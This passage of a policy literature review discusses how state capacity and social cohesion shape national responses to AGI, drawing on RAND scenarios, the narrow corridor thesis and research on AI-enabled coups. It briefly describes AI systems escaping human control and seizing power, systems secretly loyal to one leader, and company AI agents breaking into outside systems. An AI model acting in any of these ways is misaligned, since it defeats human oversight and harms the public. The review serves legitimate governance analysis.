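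Niu compared each country with itself over time. When a country's online services improved, the database was less likely to contain any incident for the following year. The coefficient was −1.004, so a rise of 0.1 on the index's 0-to-1 scale went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood. But online services had no clear link to the number of incidents per million people.

Niu prefers the interpretation that capable governments deal with failures inside the administration, where journalists never hear of them, over the more obvious one that they prevent failures. His title refers to imperial China, where officials who controlled the flow of documents could decide what the emperor learned. In one story, a chancellor presented a deer at court and called it a horse, then punished those who contradicted him. An AI system that selects and summarizes documents for a minister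 could have similar influence without any intention to deceive.

Incident counts cannot show which of the two interpretations is correct, because the database can look the same whether a country has fewer failures or fewer of its failures become public. Suppose a country has 10 serious failures a year and each has a 20 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one becomes public is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If better administration cuts the failures to 2, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. It also falls to 36 percent if the country still has 10 failures but each has only a 4.4 percent chance of becoming public.

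The statistical evidence is also thin. The 80 observations come from only ten countries, and the UN publishes its index every two years. With so few countries, a reasonable 95 percent range for the effect of a 0.1-point rise in the index runs from a drop of about 21 points to an increase of 1. A second method gave a clearer result but could use only six countries, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and does not claim that digital government causes silence.

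He supports his interpretation with two scandals in countries that score very highly on digital government. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically sent welfare recipients false debt notices, and the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. Both did great harm before the authorities corrected them. These cases show that a highly digital state can overlook its own failures for years, but not how often this happens, since famous scandals are a poor sample of administrative errors. Independent audits of randomly selected AI systems would be a much better test, because auditors would find failures whether or not anybody had complained.

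### Readiness indices

Several organizations rank countries by how well prepared they are for AI, but it is not obvious what the scores measure or whether they can stand in for state capacity. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared five indicators: the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index (which covers 193 countries), the International Monetary Fund's index, selected figures from Stanford University's AI Index, the UN's digital government index and broadband subscriptions. A single factor accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in all five, so a country that does well on one usually does well on the others.

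Agreement among the indices does not show that they measure capacity. They could agree because they all rise with wealth, since rich countries have more broadband, more graduates and better government websites. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that readiness was still linked to digital government after they controlled for income per head, population and region, so the scores reflect more than wealth. But the readiness and digital government indices both count infrastructure and skills, which weakens this evidence.

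Tracking countries over time is more informative than comparing them in a single year. Across about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, neither a rise in readiness nor the adoption of a national AI strategy predicted a clear improvement in digital government afterwards. Five years may be too short for such effects to appear. Readiness indices seem mostly to reflect financial and administrative advantages that countries built up over decades.

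The indices are even less useful for judging control of dangerous systems. The United States scored 84.8 out of 100 in 2023, France 76.1, Germany 75.3 and China about 70. China lost points on openness and ethics, which have little to do with its ability to enforce rules. The American score reflects the country's technology companies and infrastructure as well as its government, and the infrastructure figures don't show that the main federal testing office has a budget of $10 million. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) notes a similar warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that data comparable across countries are limited and AI policy is changing fast.

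### The narrow corridor

A better-equipped state could also use AI against its own citizens. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. If the state becomes much stronger than society, it turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that nobody can restrain. If society or powerful private groups overpower it, the result is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot enforce laws or settle disputes. A country stays in the corridor between these outcomes only if state and society both keep growing stronger.

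In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government needs many people to watch a population, read its messages and punish dissent, and some of them may refuse. AGI could do much of this work without refusing. On the other side, companies, criminals or ordinary citizens with AGI might become able to do things the state can neither match nor prevent, and people might stop seeing any reason to obey it.

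Bullock and colleagues describe these dangers at three levels of government. Officials now use discretion in individual cases, such as whether to excuse a late form, and AI could take over those decisions. Connected systems could replace whole departments, leaving nobody clearly responsible. AI could also change how voters learn about the government and make their wishes known. They recommend meaningful human oversight, technology that protects privacy, and new ways for citizens to take part.

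One of their examples shows why the despotic outcome is not automatic. A government introduced a system to detect fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. But the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no process for handling the warnings, so the better information did little good. A government that has trouble acting on such warnings may also have trouble running a surveillance state, at least until AI can do the follow-up too.

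The corridor argument's main weakness is that it can explain almost any result. If governments gain power from AGI, this fits the danger of a despotic state, and if they lose power, it fits the danger of an absent one. Bullock and colleagues give no way to predict which is more likely in a given country. Their framework is more useful as a warning against treating all state capacity as good. An agency that can inspect a company's models is easier to keep in check than one that can read every citizen's messages, but both abilities would raise a country's score on a general measure of state capacity.

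Recent events in the United States show some of both dangers. Private companies' AI agents have broken into outside systems before any government knew, and a few presidential advisers took a company's models offline without publicly explaining the evidence. More technical staff would help with the first problem, while the second calls for courts, published reasons for decisions, and agencies that a president cannot easily silence.

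### Building capacity before the rules

Governments rarely know which rules they will need, so they risk fixing bad rules in place if they act early and acting too late if they wait. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, not Justin Bullock, who co-wrote the corridor paper) propose that governments first build the ability to regulate and decide on most of the rules later. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years and that its benefits will probably exceed its risks. They also assume that it will eventually need some governing, that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build.

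Their plan includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure information sharing with allies, government testing before release and standards for protecting models from theft. They also want legal definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a law. They think the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

Raising CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would cost an extra $690 million over ten years, which is small compared with the possible losses. If a serious AI accident would do $100 billion of damage, the extra money would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.69 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would do so, but the required effect is modest, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from avoiding unnecessary rules.

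The assumption about long lead times is less certain. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, and within three years companies were listing the vulnerabilities it had found. A government with money and political support can evidently build a specialized testing team fairly fast. Winter and Bullock could reply that three years is a long time in AI, and that Britain's team is useful now because it started before Mythos existed. Training inspectors and passing laws that give them access would probably take longer than hiring researchers.

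Opponents of regulation can reasonably object to the claim that optimists and pessimists should both support the plan, because compulsory testing before release is already a rule, and an agency with inspectors and flexible legal definitions will find it easier to impose others. In Besley and Persson's model, any party that expects to lose power is similarly reluctant to invest in state capacity. Narrow powers would make the investment safer for both sides. For example, an agency could have the right to see test results but need a new law to block a model.

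A government can also lose capacity faster than it can build it, as the removal of CAISI's head after four days showed. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law, making it harder for a president to abolish or ignore. Transformer reports that the bill's sponsors wanted to authorize more money, but a House budget rule limited them to $20 million. Charlie Bullock told the site that with this money CAISI could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better", and that a larger increase might have to wait until "some scary thing happens".

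## Forecasts and scenario arguments about AGI

Nobody has data on how divided countries handle AGI, so writers extrapolate from history or construct scenarios. In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), Michael Mazarr makes the most direct case that society matters. He applies the traits from his 2022 historical study to AI and argues that success in the AI era is mainly a social challenge, not a technological one.

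### Mazarr's argument

Mazarr expects many countries to have access to capable AI, so he thinks any lasting advantage will come from how societies use it. In a June interview on a RAND podcast (2026), he compared France and Britain in the Industrial Revolution. French scientists were just as inventive, but Britain had more private capital and more engineers who experimented with new machines. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years reforming child labour, workers' rights and politics.

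AI could strengthen or weaken the social traits on his list. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to leading American ones, he says, many Chinese writers took it as a sign that the country's ambitions were coming true. But people who let AI do their thinking, or expect it to take their jobs, may lose their ambition. AI could help a citizen win a dispute with a government agency, or make the agency even harder to deal with.

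Mazarr fears that AI will deepen existing fractures in the United States. To most people AI is far more mysterious than a railway engine was, and many see it as a threat to their jobs. He expects AI to add to the sense of lost control behind the Brexit slogan "take back control". If people also conclude that their elected officials don't have their interests at heart, they will trust the government even less.

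RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026), a newsletter, lists his recommendations:

- build AI expertise in government
- spread AI skills throughout society
- use AI and targeted laws to improve the information people get
- combine AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy
- support uses of AI that widen opportunity

He told RAND that most of the work should come from local governments, schools, firms, charities and individuals rather than Washington. In education, for example, he wants two to five years of experiments, with researchers collecting data on the results. He says a country might have taken 10 to 40 years over such a reform in the Industrial Revolution, but admits that now "we don't have that much time".

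Mazarr's evidence supports a broader claim than that cohesion matters. The British advantages he cites, capital and engineers, are close to the skills and markets that Ding emphasizes. His other main example is the Cold War, which he thinks the United States and its allies won because their societies were more open and adaptable. Openness is different from unity, since the Soviet government was much better at suppressing disagreement. His plan might suit a divided country, because school boards in Texas and Vermont can run different experiments without having to agree.

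Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also treats public trust as decisive, and argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to everyday use. It attributes this to central coordination and a public more willing to accept AI after decades in which technology visibly improved daily life. If that explanation is right, visible benefits from AI might make Americans more accepting too.

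### RAND's eight scenarios

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) pay less attention to society. They sort possible futures by whether one actor or several develop AGI, and by whether the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or development stops. They tested early versions in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, then revised them. They chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so we can't judge how probable an outcome is by counting the scenarios in which it happens.

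| Scenario | What happens | Role of cohesion | Role of state strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI; the United States and its allies pull ahead | Society copes with short-term disruption; unity among allies matters more | Export controls and flexible regulation preserve the lead |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China reach rough parity | Little | Both can pay for AGI and use it militarily |
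| The Wild Frontier | AGI becomes cheap and spreads widely | Political radicals may use AGI to disrupt society | States lose control and run short of resources |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers partly evade | Little; the distrust is between governments | Governments can restrict AGI but not fully verify compliance |
| The New '90s | The American government controls AGI and dominates | AGI must not undermine the state's legitimacy | Essential for directing development and managing disruption |
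| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains most from AGI | Polarization, distrust and unrest weaken the United States | Central control helps China contain disruption |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape human control and take power | Little | Governments depend on systems they cannot switch off |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears falling behind for good and may use force | Fear of losing control at home adds to the pressure on Chinese leaders | Effective American chip controls increase that fear |

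Only Authoritarian Advantage makes American division central, and in that scenario AI causes much of the division through unemployment and disinformation. The scenario also assumes that AGI suits authoritarian governments, partly because a loyal AI adviser would tell a dictator the truth when human subordinates would not. This is a large assumption, since similar systems in The AGI Coup pursue goals of their own. A ruler who could not check his adviser would be in the same position as the emperor in Niu's story about the chancellor.

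Cohesion plays a small role in most scenarios partly because of how Pavel and colleagues organized them. They warn that their interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have focused on technical factors. But nearly all the interviewees worried that society would not be resilient enough to cope with AGI, even if the AGI did what its makers intended.

### Resilience as an advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats this resilience as a way for a country to get ahead. He expects AI accidents to become normal, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued accidents are in complex, tightly connected systems. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and unrest. In his example, a country that gets advanced AI second but has 5 percent lower costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

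How long the runner-up takes to catch up depends on the size of the costs. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts two years late. If the winner's annual cost is C, the runner-up catches up 2 × (100 − 0.95C)/(0.05C) years after the winner starts.

| Winner's annual cost | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Years until the runner-up catches up |
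|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 362 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| 105 | −5 | 0.25 | Ahead from the start |

A small advantage in resilience therefore decides which country ends up ahead only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. In the last row, the runner-up is ahead even before it has advanced AI, provided the winner's accidents don't spread abroad. The example also leaves out reinvestment. A winner that used its early gains to build better AI might increase its lead every year.

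Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief in such a lasting lead is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They propose greater resilience as part of a strategy to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to race or attack. This is probably the best argument that a strong society would make a government more cautious.

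Much of what Jackson recommends depends more on competence than on cohesion. Firms can limit how fast their AI agents act, and power companies can keep manual controls as a backup. He even wants the public to be less trusting of AI advice and of images that may be fake. Trust in government matters more after an accident. The poor response to Hurricane Katrina damaged that trust, and he warns that mishandling an AI incident could cause a backlash against the technology. He also thinks helping displaced workers gives a country an advantage, because displacement can lead to unrest.

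Resilience also has a collective-action problem. A firm may not bother to protect itself if a careless firm connected to it can pass on the damage anyway. A capable regulator might solve this even in a divided country, much as the outside enforcer did in the Kampala games.

### American instability as a risk factor

People who study threats to humanity's long-term future use the term "risk factor" for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The philosopher Toby Ord gives war between great powers as an example in *The Precipice* (2020). *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that American instability deserves similar attention.

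In the essay's scenario, media companies and party primaries reward politicians for inflaming their supporters, so voters come to see the other party as a threat and tolerate leaders who break democratic rules. Eventually such a leader either takes power and keeps it, or fails and his supporters turn to violence. Authoritarian rule or civil conflict would then disrupt the country with the largest efforts to reduce the risks from AI and engineered diseases, and could destroy the fortunes that pay for much of this work. Even without a collapse, the essay expects polarization to leave the government dysfunctional.

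The essay cites a 4 percent annual risk of civil conflict, which would compound to 34 percent over ten years. The figure comes from the political scientist Barbara Walter's account of research for the CIA. It applies to countries that are partly democratic and partly autocratic and whose politics is organizing along ethnic lines. The essay expresses doubt that the United States belongs in this group. Only one of the ratings it draws on had put the country in the in-between category, and the same project reclassified it as a democracy for 2021. Researchers also suspect that the category predicts conflict because it indicates a weak government, which the United States does not have.

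A second forecast came from Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors to democratic causes. In 2022 he gave American democracy a 50 percent chance of failing within six years, or about 11 percent a year. The forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to judge.

In a 2021 article in *The Atlantic*, the Irish journalist Fintan O'Toole argued that prophecies of civil war can help bring one about, because each side prepares for violence from the other. The usual remedy, making people feel warmer towards the other party, did nothing to protect democratic rules in the experiments Kleinfeld describes. The essay expresses very low confidence in most of the solutions it discusses.

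The link from instability to an AI disaster is the hardest to establish. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States stays stable, and there is a 20 percent chance of a breakdown. If a breakdown would raise the risk to 15 percent, the overall risk is 11 percent. If it would instead damage the American AI industry so badly that the risk fell to 8 percent, the overall risk is 9.6 percent, which is lower than if the country were certain to stay stable. An authoritarian takeover that left the laboratories working seems more dangerous than a civil conflict that closed them, because the technology would survive without the checks on its use.

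### The case for division

Some scholars think that division protects a country from its own government. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied disastrous government schemes, including Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers under Ujamaa, a programme that also strengthened national identity. He concluded that the worst disasters happened only where an authoritarian state pursued an ambitious plan and society was too weak to resist.

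Scott's argument applies readily to a national AGI programme, although he was not writing about AI. If its leaders could not undo a serious mistake, avoiding one would be well worth losing a year to political quarrels. Opponents who distrust the government would also have the strongest motive to look for faults that loyal officials had missed.

Requiring several bodies to approve a decision can block reckless programmes, but it can also block good laws. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve a programme, and each would wrongly approve a reckless one 30 percent of the time. A reckless programme would then go ahead only 2.7 percent of the time. But if each body would approve a good safety law 70 percent of the time, that law would pass only 34 percent of the time. A government AGI programme would need money from Congress, so political division could stop it. Private laboratories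 can build AGI without a vote, so division would not stop them, but it could block a law to restrain them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace them and be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. The paper therefore recommends that several independent groups have access to the most powerful systems and oversee their use. By this argument, a country with rival companies, strong courts and a real opposition is much safer than a united one with a single national project.

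This is a convincing case for separate centres of power, which the narrow corridor argument also supports, but not for hostility between parties. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of American voters would punish a candidate for undemocratic behaviour, and that strong partisans were less likely to. A hostile opposition may watch the president closely, but hostility also gives the president's party a reason to excuse a seizure of power.

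Unity can also make a country race harder. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that talk of a race can encourage developers to neglect safety, even if nobody is racing. If the whole country accepts such talk, no powerful group is left to question whether the rival is as close as the government claims. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted and welcomed a government AGI project comparable to the one that built the atomic bomb. Mazarr counts Chinese pride in DeepSeek as a potential strength, but that pride could also make a pause harder for Chinese leaders to accept.

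A country could also unite behind caution. In the AP-NORC polling, Americans considered keeping AI under human control more important than competing with China, so a more united American public might demand restraint, at least until a crisis with China changed its priorities.

### How AGI may differ from earlier technologies

AGI may arrive much faster than earlier technologies spread. Britain's success would then be weaker evidence, because Britain had decades to correct its mistakes. Cases in which governments had to use whatever they already had, such as the early months of COVID-19, would become more relevant. A government that must act within months cannot first train inspectors or win back the public's trust. Political deadlock would also do more damage, because AI changes much more in two years than railways did.

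In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to separate successful countries from unsuccessful ones, but think this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim. If it does take longer, history remains a reasonable guide to how societies adopt AI and adjust to it, but a worse guide to controlling dangerous abilities, because these matter as soon as one laboratory has them.

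A few firms control the most advanced AI, whereas thousands of farmers and factory owners bought threshing machines and steam engines. Unless AGI becomes as cheap as in Pavel and colleagues' Wild Frontier scenario, this concentration makes evidence from pandemics and village studies a weaker guide to AI safety. It also makes a small team of inspectors with legal powers more valuable than a large bureaucracy, and it strengthens the case for independent oversight because it gives each firm's leaders unusual power.

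AI may also change trust and administration while governments are trying to manage the technology. Most cross-country studies treat both as fairly stable causes, so a rapid change would weaken any prediction based on a country's current scores. Trust could fall quickly if AI displaced many workers, as the research on robots and radical voting suggests, or if criminals used it to impersonate officials after a disaster, which Jackson warns about. Administration could improve just as quickly if AI improved a weak state's tax collection or inspections the way smartcards improved payments in Andhra Pradesh. A divided country with a poor administration today could therefore handle AGI better than its history suggests, while a trusting and capable one could lose both advantages within a few years.
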